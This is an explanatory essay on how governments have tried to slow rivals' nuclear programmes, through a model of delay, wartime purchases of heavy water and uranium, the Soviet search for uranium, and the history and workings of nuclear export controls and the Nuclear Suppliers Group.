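# Export controls, sabotage and diplomacy as means of slowing dangerous technology

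## What slowing a technology means and how delay is measured

Governments have often tried to stop their rivals from acquiring dangerous technologies, or at least to delay them. They refuse to sell materials and machines, impose sanctions, sabotage or bomb facilities, recruit or kill scientists, and negotiate limits that inspectors check. The record of such efforts is longest and best studied for nuclear weapons. Governments have used similar methods against chemical, biological and missile programmes and against the Soviet bloc's access to computers, and they now apply some of them to the chips used to train artificial intelligence.

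Nearly all of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same goods or knowledge serve civilian and military purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. A flat ban on enrichment would therefore hurt the power stations too, and civilian plants can provide cover for a weapons programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, still allows members to build their own plants for making reactor fuel. As Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine *Asterisk*, a state can therefore come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

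### Four goals, two kinds of measure

A government that sets out to "slow" a rival's programme may have any of four aims: to prevent the programme altogether, to delay the weapon, to cap the programme (say, at a number of warheads or a level of enrichment), or to reverse it. Reversal, usually called rollback, means that the rival reduces or abandons what it has begun. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, counts even small steps away from a weapon as rollback, so the word does not imply that the programme ends.

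A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. With nuclear weapons, prevention worked tolerably, and Robichaud credits security guarantees, treaties, export controls and sanctions with keeping the number of nuclear states low. Capping did not work, as the United States and the Soviet Union came out of the Cold War with 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Delay differs from the others because its value depends on what people do with the time. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, give the usual reason for wanting delay, which is that diplomacy may take months or years and an embargo can hold a programme back in the meantime.

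Researchers also sort the methods by what they act on. Supply-side controls, such as export controls, sabotage and air strikes, deny a government the means to build a weapon. Demand-side measures, such as a promise to defend the country, affect whether its government wants the weapon. Sanctions can do both, by cutting off parts for a weapons programme and by making leaders question whether the bomb is worth pursuing.

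The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that nuclear capacity had spread so widely that supply controls were of declining use and might even breed resentment of the NPT. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, re-examined the estimates behind that view and found them unreliable. Stephen Meyer had counted 34 states able to build nuclear weapons in 1982, using indicators such as whether a country manufactured cars, which was taken as a sign that it had explosives and electronics specialists. Richard Stoll counted 48 in 1992, but he assumed that any state could get uranium on the open market. His method also rated North Korea as not capable in 1992, although it had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from a reactor. A later index ranked Trinidad and Tobago ahead of North Korea in 2001, five years before the first North Korean test.

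Sagan objects that all these counts leave out nuclear material, which every bomb requires. If he is right, far fewer states are close to a weapon than the counts suggest, and controls on supply can still be effective.

### What a nuclear programme needs

A nuclear weapons programme starts with uranium ore. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The programme can enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, today usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Or it can run uranium through a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Either way, it also needs a weapon design and people who can make everything work.

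The need for skilled people is easy to underrate. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, stresses tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and from working with experts and can't get from blueprints. Still, obtaining the material usually takes the longest. Brown and colleagues note that the basics of weapon design have long been public, but no one can buy bomb material on the open market. A government has to build an industry to produce it.

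Two standard measures describe how much nuclear material could make a bomb and how fast a state could produce it. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, cannot rule out someone making one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not counting the additional time needed to build a working weapon. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the nuclear agreement of 2015 and at about a year under it.

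Enrichment percentages mislead people here, because 60% sounds a long way from the 90% or so that counts as weapons grade. It isn't. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Enriching means getting rid of the 993:

- At 4%, about the level of power-reactor fuel, some 825 of them are gone.
- At 20%, 965 are gone.
- At 60%, 988 are gone.
- At 90%, 992 are gone.

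Going from 60% to 90% means removing four more atoms. This is slightly simplified, because real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but the standard formula for enrichment effort gives much the same answer. If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, material at 60% has already had about 97% of the work needed to reach 90%.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a government can get its bomb material from centrifuges in six years or from a plutonium reactor in eight. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If nobody interferes, it picks centrifuges and has a bomb in year six. If its rivals cut off all centrifuge parts before it starts, it builds the reactor instead and has a bomb in year eight. A total embargo on centrifuge parts therefore delays the bomb by two years.

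Blocking the fastest route to a technology can delay the builder by no more than the gap between that route and the next fastest. If a reactor would take two years longer than centrifuges, a one-year hold-up in centrifuge parts delays the builder by one year, but a ten-year hold-up delays it by only two, because the builder switches to the reactor. To cause a longer delay, rivals have to obstruct the reactor as well.

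The length of the delay depends on when the embargo comes. If it comes after three years of work on centrifuges, and none of that work is useful for the reactor, the eight-year reactor route starts in year three and the bomb arrives in year eleven, five years late. A builder who expects the embargo can cut the delay back to two years by starting both routes at once, but must then pay for two programmes.

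Tasks can also run at the same time. Suppose designing the weapon takes three years and can be done while the centrifuges are running, and the material will be ready in year six. Delaying the designers by two years doesn't delay the bomb, because they finish in year five and still have to wait for the material. If they are delayed by four years, they finish in year seven, and the bomb is delayed by one year. Project planners call the spare time slack, and they call the chain of tasks that has none the critical path.

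Finally the builder reacts. It hires more engineers, runs the plant at night, pays smugglers. If switching to the reactor costs two years and the extra effort wins back nine months, the real loss is fifteen months. That is the net delay:

net delay = time lost to the measure − time regained by greater effort or another route

In this example, the two years already allow for the change of route, so only the nine months remain to subtract. The result can be negative. A government with a small weapons budget may take an embargo or an attack as proof that it needs the weapon, double the budget and finish early. Petrovics objects to studies that grade policies only as successes or failures because they group policies that did nothing with those that made matters worse.

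Brown and colleagues built a computer model with all these parts and ran it on an imaginary, medium-sized developing country. An outside power first picks some tasks to delay. The builder sees which ones, chooses among three enrichment methods and spends money to speed up whatever it can. Without interference, the project takes 260 weeks. If the outside power delays the two best-chosen tasks and the builder never notices, it takes 356 weeks. If the builder knows and adapts as well as it can, it takes 348. Adaptation therefore recovers eight of the 96 weeks lost, leaving a net delay of 88 weeks, about a third of the project's original length.

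Eight weeks is a surprisingly poor return on adapting. It happens because the three enrichment methods share a vulnerable step, so switching between them does not help much. In other runs Brown and colleagues fixed the builder's budget and varied the number of delayed tasks:

| Tasks delayed | Weeks to finish with $380 million | Weeks to finish with $480 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 312 |
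| 2 | 350 | 340 |
| 3 | 352 | 352 |
| 4 | 368 | 368 |

With the smaller budget, delaying one task sets the builder back 56 weeks, and delaying a second adds 34 more. Further tasks add less, though the figure for three tasks may be too low because the search stopped before finding the best plan, which could have extended the project to as much as 374 weeks. An extra $100 million shortens the project by about ten weeks when two tasks are delayed, and by little or nothing in the other cases.

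The best target may not lie on the critical path, although military planners who saw the problem tended to assume that it does. In the paper's small example, delaying any critical task sets the project back two weeks, but delaying a long task with two weeks of slack sets the project back four, because that task takes six extra weeks to recover.

In one run, the imaginary country buys its highly enriched uranium ready-made, and the undisturbed project still takes 208 weeks. Making the material is the bottleneck, but removing that step saves only one year out of five, because the rest of the work takes nearly as long.

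This model fixes the length of each delay in advance and puts all the interference before the project begins. It also assumes that the builder picks the quickest way forward, which real builders don't always do. Pakistan dropped its own simple centrifuge for a more complicated design that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that the resulting machine took six years to complete, against an average of two for simpler home-grown ones. The stolen plans were incomplete and came without their designers' know-how. A builder that takes such a shortcut can cause the delay its rivals want, and outside measures deserve no credit for the years lost.

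### Why success is hard to judge

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the history country by country and found that 31 states had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa has since dismantled its weapons, leaving nine states with them. Published summaries of the paper differ on how many states launched programmes. The Belfer Center at Harvard gives 17, while the paper's co-publisher gives 16 in an otherwise identical summary.

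Counting states by their nuclear weapons status requires defining the categories. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's list, treats a state as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders look into acquiring them without a dedicated programme, as pursuing them if it has an active programme, and as possessing them if it has a device it can deliver, tested or not. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not count as possessors because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil.

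Other scholars classify programmes differently. Montgomery lists Australia among the states that explored a weapons programme, but Jo and Gartzke, in the codebook to their dataset, say it had none because they regard its work with Britain in the 1950s as a joint project led by Britain. Montgomery adds that "exploration" covers a wide range, since Sweden got much further than Japan. Colgan (2019), in *American Bias in Global Security Studies Data*, finds that another widely used list, by Singh and Way, contains judgments that arguably favour the United States.

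Dates are less reliable than totals. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that the start and end of a programme are often ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold under different dates. A three-year error in the start date can put the estimate of the delay off by three years too. Secrecy makes delay even harder to measure, because a programme that a few officials discussed and dropped may have left only a folder in a closed archive, or nothing, whereas one that ended in a test left public evidence. The record therefore probably misses some of the cases in which prevention worked best.

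The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Even a perfect record would contain only what happened. The argument over Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor has lasted for decades partly because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the strike.

Old forecasts are an unreliable baseline for measuring delay. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, but the difference may reflect bad forecasting as well as successful controls. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* scores American intelligence estimates against Bleek's list and finds that 48.9% of the judgments from 1957–58 were correct, compared with 82.7% of those from 1960–66. The early mistakes were mostly false alarms. Analysts wrongly expected several states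 to pursue nuclear weapons, including Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Using the 1958 estimates as the baseline would therefore credit non-proliferation policy with stopping states that were never pursuing them. Analysts also erred in the other direction. In 1949 American intelligence named 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one within months.

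A forecast may also fail because people believed it and acted to prevent the outcome. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) makes this argument about civilian nuclear power. A power programme raises a state's technical ability to build weapons, but it also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, draws outside pressure, and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Much of that restraint exists because officials feared that nuclear power would spread the bomb and acted on that fear, so Miller calls the forecast at least partly a self-defeating prophecy. If a state has no bomb, that outcome alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong or prompted a successful response.

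Selection effects also distort comparisons between methods. They arise when the cases that receive a measure differ from the rest at the outset. Harsh measures mostly fall on governments that have already ignored milder ones, so they may fail more often even if they are no less effective. Suppose ten governments are considering building nuclear weapons, and all face a threat of sanctions. Eight stop because of the threat. Two continue, are sanctioned and build the weapons anyway. A researcher who studies only the sanctions that were imposed will record two failures out of two, though the threat deterred eight of the ten governments. Robichaud describes the actual record in similar terms, with mixed results in the hard cases and a deterrent effect on other states.

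The same bias in reverse can make friendly offers look more effective than they are, if they go mostly to governments that were half ready to give up. Petrovics compared policies towards weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting commitments to cooperate did most to encourage rollback, while coercion carried the greatest risk of backfiring. The analysis controls for other influences on a state's decisions, but it is much harder to control for how badly a leader wanted the bomb, which is likely to affect both how other states treat a government and how it responds.

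## Buying up scarce raw materials

Buying a material before a rival can get it is probably the oldest way of controlling supply. A government finds out where the material comes from and signs contracts for the whole output of every mine or plant it can reach. It stores what it doesn't need and presses the remaining owners not to sell to the rival. The scheme works if the rival gets less than the minimum its programme requires, whatever share of the world's supply the buyer owns. France tried it in 1940 with heavy water, and the United States and Britain tried it from 1944 with uranium.

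### The Norwegian heavy water

By the end of 1939 physicists in France, Germany and the United States had concluded that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction only with a moderator, a substance that slows the neutrons released when atoms split. The best candidate was heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. A ton of ordinary water holds about 150 grams of heavy water. Only one company, Norsk Hydro, produced it by the kilogram, as a by-product of splitting water with cheap hydroelectric power. In early 1940 the company had nearly 200 kilograms in stock and was making about ten more a month.

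The German chemicals cartel IG Farben, which held shares in Norsk Hydro, was the first to ask for the company's heavy water. In January 1940 it offered to buy the whole stock and asked what it would cost to raise production tenfold. Norsk Hydro asked what the heavy water was for, got no proper answer and refused. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who later directed France's atomic energy commission, gives this account in a collection by Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues (1995), *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945*.

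France had a better connection to Norsk Hydro. French investors had put up 90% of the company's founding capital in 1905, according to BNP Paribas' *The Perilous Mission of a Paris Banker during the 'Phoney War'*, and a Paris bank still managed the relationship. The French armaments minister sent one of the bank's executives, Jacques Allier, to Oslo to buy the stock of heavy water. On 9 March 1940, Norsk Hydro's general manager, Axel Aubert, agreed instead to lend France all 185.5 kilograms free of charge, to be bought or returned after the war. He also agreed to reserve future production for France if the experiments succeeded. Norsk Hydro was to get 15% of the profits from any resulting technology.

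Allier booked seats to both Amsterdam and Scotland and pretended to load the cans onto the Amsterdam plane. German fighters forced that plane down at Hamburg, where searchers found no heavy water. The heavy water went to Scotland and reached Paris on 18 March. Germany invaded Norway three weeks later and soon controlled the plant.

Germany had lost the existing stock of heavy water but now controlled the plant that produced it. At ten kilograms a month, replacing the stock would have taken about eighteen months, which is a reasonable first guess at the delay. German physicists in Leipzig repeated a crucial French experiment in May 1942, nearly a year and a half after the original. The match may be a coincidence, because Norsk Hydro increased production under the occupation.

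Germany would not have built a bomb even without the delay. Its scientists told the government that they could not build one before the war ended, and by autumn 1942 the government had given up the idea. Ole Kristian Grimnes, a historian writing in the same collection, concludes that heavy water played no part in that decision. The shortage of heavy water, which later Allied raids on the plant made worse, probably did help prevent Germany from getting a reactor to work.

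The loan did more for the borrowers. Two of the French scientists took the cans of heavy water to England in June 1940, and their experiment at Cambridge that December showed for the first time that natural uranium could yield atomic energy. Goldschmidt argues that this result influenced President Roosevelt's decision in October 1941 to give uranium research the highest priority. The experiment also showed that a reactor would need three to six tons of heavy water, so the whole stock was about a twenty-fifth of what was needed.

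The Americans built their first reactors with very pure graphite as the moderator, instead of heavy water. A chokepoint is an input made by so few suppliers that they can withhold it, and heavy water was one only for builders who had no other moderator.

### The Combined Development Trust

Building an atomic bomb required uranium or perhaps thorium, which can be converted into another bomb material, uranium-233. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy both metals. Its chairman, General Leslie Groves, also headed the Manhattan Project, which was building the American bomb. He wanted ore for his own factories and wanted to keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union.

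The search for deposits was code-named Murray Hill. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff worked through tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries. The Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

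The most important source of uranium was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, owned by Union Minière. Under the 1944 agreement printed in the U.S. State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, Belgium promised to keep all uranium and thorium ore in its territories under "effective control", and the Trust was to sign a purchase contract with Union Minière's agent. In 1945 the Brazilian and Dutch governments also agreed to withhold their supplies from the Soviet Union. The purchases succeeded in supplying American factories. By January 1947 the Manhattan Project had collected about 9,100 tons of uranium material, 68.3% of it from the Congo, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

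Denying uranium to others was more awkward, partly because a refusal to sell reveals information. In 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent tried to buy uranium compounds in the United States. Officials turned him down, but Groves had the decision reversed. According to Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Groves reasoned that a refusal would tell Moscow that uranium mattered, and that the shipment might lead American agents to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union got about 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, far too little for a reactor. Owners of ore can also learn from a buyer's interest. Minutes published by the U.S. State Department show that by December 1945 Groves was warning of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium.

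That month he also reported how much the Trust controlled. The figures come from his letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*:

| Supply | Trust's group of countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade uranium deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
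| Large low-grade uranium deposits usable in ten years or more, at any cost | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |
| Thorium | about 65% (India, Brazil) | about 35% |

The first number was the Trust's share of current output, but people often repeat it as the Trust's share of the world's uranium ore, and so does the Nuclear Museum. Groves estimated that nearly two-thirds of the large low-grade deposits would be outside the Trust's reach in the long run. He also wrote that complete control was impossible, and that Soviet ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

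Even if the 97% figure had been accurate, that share might not have been enough, because a first bomb needs little uranium by mining standards. Groves took 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the practical minimum for an atomic project. According to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (Medvedev, 2015), Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked for 200 tons of uranium metal. Those 200 tons were only two or three per cent of what the Manhattan Project had collected by 1947.

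### The forecasts of a Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves had told Congress that it would need twenty years to build one. Most other forecasts were shorter, but nearly all were still too long. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the physicist Leo Szilard predicted six years in October 1945, and that Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted five in 1946, after considering each country's access to uranium, among other things. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, and the Air Force was the only institution that got the date right.

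Groves's error was only partly about ore. He also thought little of Soviet industry, and American manufacturers encouraged this view. War on the Rocks describes testimony by an executive of Union Carbide, which worked on the American plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, a method that pushes uranium gas through very fine barriers. The executive believed that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build such a plant, and five just to develop the barriers.

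The first Soviet bomb used plutonium from a reactor, so it didn't need the enrichment plant. The estimate was wrong even for the plant. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at Russia's main weapons laboratory, dates the decision to build the plant to December 1945 and its first highly enriched uranium to November 1949.

Evidence that the ore shortage was easing reached the West well before the test. According to Henry Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the British learned in 1946 that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore was leaving Czechoslovakia for a town near Moscow every ten days. They also learned that the Russians had told a German factory to start making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. At that rate, with enough ore, Kurchatov could have had his 200 tons in under four months. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem for American intelligence,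 credits such findings with persuading the Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. Groves was still publishing his doubts about Soviet industry in 1948.

### Where the Soviet uranium came from

In early 1945 the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Its known deposits lay mostly in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, where the ore was poor and scattered and had to be carried along mountain paths by donkey and camel. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, reports that a large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. The secret police took over the mines and put prisoners to work in them, but in spring 1945 they could count only 430 tons of ore. Even at the highest grade recorded at the country's oldest uranium mine, that ore would have contained less than 20 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of oxide in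 May.

Chernyshev puts Soviet mine output for 1945 at another seven tons. Anyone who had known these figures and extended them would have concluded that the Soviet Union needed almost 30 years to collect 200 tons, so a forecast of twenty years was not foolish if it was based only on ore supply.

It left out Germany. The German bomb project had stockpiled uranium, some of it from the Belgian Congo, and Soviet physicists followed their army into Germany to look for it. Under interrogation, a company manager told two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, that a large consignment was in Neustadt, a name shared by about ten towns in the Soviet zone. Oleynikov recounts that they tried nine before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather factory in Neustadt am Glewe. Another team recovered nearly 100 tons from a plant at Oranienburg, which the Americans had bombed to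 keep it out of Soviet hands.

Altogether, the Soviet Union took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany, along with some metal. Chernyshev estimates that this could yield 150 to 200 tons of metal, which was most or all of what Kurchatov had asked for. The first experimental reactor, started in December 1946, used 46 tons of uranium, and the reactor that made plutonium for the bomb used 150 tons.

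After the captured stocks, the Soviet Union's next source of uranium was the mines of Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which had supplied about 73% of its accumulated uranium by 1949. Meanwhile, Soviet prospectors searched everywhere with the help of mountaineers. The Soviet Union and its allies eventually opened more than 50 deposits holding 84,000 tons.

Geologists hadn't found these deposits earlier because they had little reason to look. Until the war, uranium was largely waste from the production of radium. The "known reserves" of 1944 were mostly places where people had once hoped to find radium or copper, so they were a poor guide to how much uranium was in the ground. American planners, too, believed that uranium was scarce. A history by Idaho National Laboratory notes that this belief continued to shape policy after the war. It made reactors that could breed their own fuel look attractive.

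Cornering a market also tends to bring out new supply, because it drives up the price and so makes it profitable to prospect and to mine poor ore. The Soviet Union had no free market in uranium, but its government responded in much the same way. In 1940 Soviet scientists struggled to get money for ore that cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. After Hiroshima cost hardly mattered, which was the one circumstance in which Groves had thought that Soviet ore might become available. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the historian David Holloway, hundreds of thousands of prisoners laboured for the project in the uranium mines and elsewhere.

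### How much time the shortage cost

The best case for the Trust starts with the Soviet project's severe shortage of uranium. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that during the war the project lacked the heavy water to build a heavy-water reactor and couldn't obtain enough uranium for a graphite one. Chernyshev argues that deciding earlier to speed up the project would hardly have produced a bomb any sooner, because there was no uranium to work with.

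Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved one year, according to Oleynikov, or "several years", according to Chernyshev. Both figures rest on Khariton's memory of Kurchatov's guess. They are also estimates of how long the shortage would have delayed the project if the Soviet Union had not found the German uranium. The actual delay after the war must have been shorter, though Mellor believes that lack of uranium still held the project up for a time. The original Soviet plan called for a test in 1947, and the ore shortage was only one of many reasons the test slipped by two years.

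The Trust did not cause the whole shortage. Before it existed, Soviet mines were already undeveloped and Germany had invaded the country. The Trust could only have cut off ore that the Soviet Union would otherwise have bought abroad, chiefly from the Congo, and Belgium might well have refused to sell to Moscow even without a contract. The Trust therefore probably added some months at most to the delay.

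Buying up uranium might have limited the number of Soviet bombs instead. In 1949 the Soviet Union had accumulated a quarter as much uranium as the United States. But the United States had made about 950 kilograms of plutonium by the end of that year, and the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms. Most of this fiftyfold gap must come from the American head start in building reactors, since the uranium gap was only fourfold. The uranium gap was closing anyway, since new Soviet supply in 1949 was already 86% of new American supply.

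Cornering a material is more likely to work when deposits are few, nothing can replace it, and new mines take longer to find and open than the rival can wait. A programme that needs thousands of tons a year is also easier to cut off than one that needs 200 tons once. China's controls on rare earths depend on the same conditions. Heavy water did not meet them, because graphite could replace it. Uranium had no good substitute, but it turned out to be common, and a first bomb took little of it. The Trust's only advantage was that exploration was slow. The Soviet Union searched for two years during the war without finding new uranium, but it obtained some when its army reached Germany.

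## Supplier groups and the control of nuclear exports

Uranium turned out to be common, but for decades only a few industrial countries made the equipment that turns it into bomb material, so governments that wanted to slow a nuclear programme focused on the equipment. An export control is a law that forbids companies to send certain goods or designs abroad without a licence. This achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine from another country, so exporting countries have formed groups that agree on what to control. The main one for nuclear goods is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which had 48 member states in 2025 (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*).

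The group's members agree by consensus on lists of goods and conditions of sale, and each government then decides under its own law whether to license a particular sale.

### From order to delivery

A frequency converter, also called an inverter, changes the frequency of the current that drives an electric motor. Lifts contain them. So do centrifuge plants, because a centrifuge has to spin much faster than ordinary mains current would drive it. Suppose a German manufacturer receives an order for forty converters from a trading company in Dubai, which says that they are for a textile mill. (The order is invented.)

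The manufacturer first checks its product against the control list. The NSG's list of dual-use goods covers only frequency converters that meet certain technical thresholds, including an output of 600 hertz or more. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60. The threshold spares lift makers from applying for licences, but a smuggler who knows it can order a model that runs just under the limit, or one that only its software keeps below it. (The list now covers software that removes such limits.) Governments also have to update control lists as new methods appear. When General Electric acquired the rights in 2006 to a laser method of enriching uranium, few people even in the nuclear industry took much notice, as Acton recounts in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Decades of research on lasers had produced nothing that looked commercially viable.

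If the converters are on the list, the manufacturer applies for a licence, naming the goods, the buyer and the end user, the person or body that will finally use them. The application includes an end-user statement, in which the mill promises to use the converters for textiles and not to pass them on. Officials check the names against intelligence and other governments' refusals. When one NSG member refuses a licence, it notifies the rest, so that a buyer turned down by Germany can't simply try Italy.

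But the mill named in the statement may not exist, or may know nothing about the order. McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* lists false end-use statements and dummy companies among Iran's methods of buying nuclear equipment. Photographs of an Iranian centrifuge plant show pressure gauges made by MKS, an American company. These gauges need a licence to leave the United States. A sales manager at the company's Shanghai subsidiary later admitted to a conspiracy that had used fraudulent licences to send thousands of such gauges to unauthorised buyers.

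An order for forty converters may also look too large for one mill. The buyer can then order five from each of eight manufacturers, in different countries and under different company names, so that each order looks reasonable by itself. The notices of refusal don't help to detect this, because nobody has refused any of the orders.

Governments use catch-all rules to control goods that are not on any list. Under the NSG's guidelines, members should control any item that is or may be intended for use in making nuclear explosives. In the European Union, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows of such a use, or if the authorities have warned it of one. These rules can cover a converter that runs just under the control threshold, but only if somebody suspects how it will be used. A seller who doesn't ask about the intended use will usually have nothing to report. The problem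 extends beyond nuclear goods. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* (Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) uses covert purchases of parts for the drones used against Ukraine to argue for closer oversight of unlisted items.

At the port, customs officers compare the shipment with its papers. They can open only a small share of containers, and few officers would recognise a centrifuge part. The Stimson Center's *US Tariffs (Re)Take Center Stage* warns that enforcing new tariffs may leave them even less time to inspect shipments. Smugglers also use transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country and changing the paperwork there. The German records show a lawful export to Dubai. A second company then relabels the crates and ships them on from a country that may not control converter exports at all.

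Finally, an official from the German embassy may visit the mill and count the converters. These visits need the host country's permission and cover only some deliveries. They come too late to prevent anything, though a failed visit can put the buyer on a blacklist. A patient smuggler keeps a few converters running in the mill to deceive inspectors, or has a new company ready to replace one that is blacklisted.

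The EU's member states rarely refuse licences to export dual-use goods. In 2022 they refused 813, covering goods worth 0.04% of the EU's total goods exports to the rest of the world. The EU takes this as a sign that its controls are well targeted, but the figure would be just as low if smugglers never applied for licences or if officials believed most of their false statements. Salisbury (2018), in *Why do entities get involved in proliferation?*, doubts that enforcement deters much of the illicit trade. Criminologists find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and for illegal exports that likelihood is low.

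### How the suppliers came together

In the 1950s the trade was much freer. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, the United States declassified much of its reactor technology, and companies began to sell it. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, under an agreement that predated the IAEA. The reactor therefore had no safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, tested a bomb on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion.

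The NPT forbids its members to supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material unless the material comes under safeguards, but it doesn't say which equipment that is. From 1971 to 1974 the Zangger Committee, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, drew up a short list. It is known as a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the demand for safeguards. France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and refused to follow a list based on it.

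After the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, invited the other main suppliers (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany) to separate talks. Stewart (2025) traces these talks through British archives in *Finally a functional regime*. The suppliers quickly agreed on a longer trigger list and a set of conditions. Buyers had to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to guard the material, and they needed consent to pass the goods on. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling enrichment or reprocessing plants. Fifteen governments published these guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978.

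The seven suppliers could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear sites. Without them, a country could admit inspectors to its imported reactor and run a secret plant elsewhere. In 1975 British officials thought that four of the seven were in favour and that two more would follow if France did. France refused. Britain considered a workaround in which safeguards would extend to every plant that inspected material passed through. American officials didn't expect it to work, but hoped that France would dislike it enough to accept a compromise.

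France had commercial reasons to be wary too. In the mid-1970s it was offering reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, while West Germany had agreed to sell sensitive technology to Brazil. In 1977 France gave in to American pressure and told Pakistan it would cancel the plant. President Carter cared more about reprocessing than about export lists, and his officials let the group lapse. Its members held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991.

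By then Pakistan had turned to centrifuges. In 1976, Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters of the kind described above. They were not on the trigger list, because their makers had not designed them specially for nuclear use. Britain took two years to decide to control them. One trade official doubted that controls would work and worried about the effect on ordinary trade, but he saw no other way to stop a pending sale. Britain then wrote to five countries that made inverters and six that might, asking each to do the same. Meanwhile, Pakistan had got its first centrifuges working.

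Stewart thinks regular meetings of the group would probably have produced such controls sooner. That may be right in general, but the inverter case supports it only weakly. Britain kept this matter from the Soviet Union, a founding member of the group, because it feared that Moscow would exploit it to win over Pakistan.

The group revived because IAEA inspectors, after the Gulf War of 1991, found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that had bought much of its equipment from Western companies. Within about a year the members had agreed to adopt a dual-use list, to notify each other when they refused an export, and to require full-scope safeguards for new sales. The chairman of the working group that wrote the list later said that the dual-use problem was well known before the war, and that the war created the political backing to address it. France dropped its objection to full-scope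 safeguards as it prepared to join the NPT. Members still looked after their own interests, and Britain's defence ministry worried that the new rules might make it harder to buy parts for British bombs.

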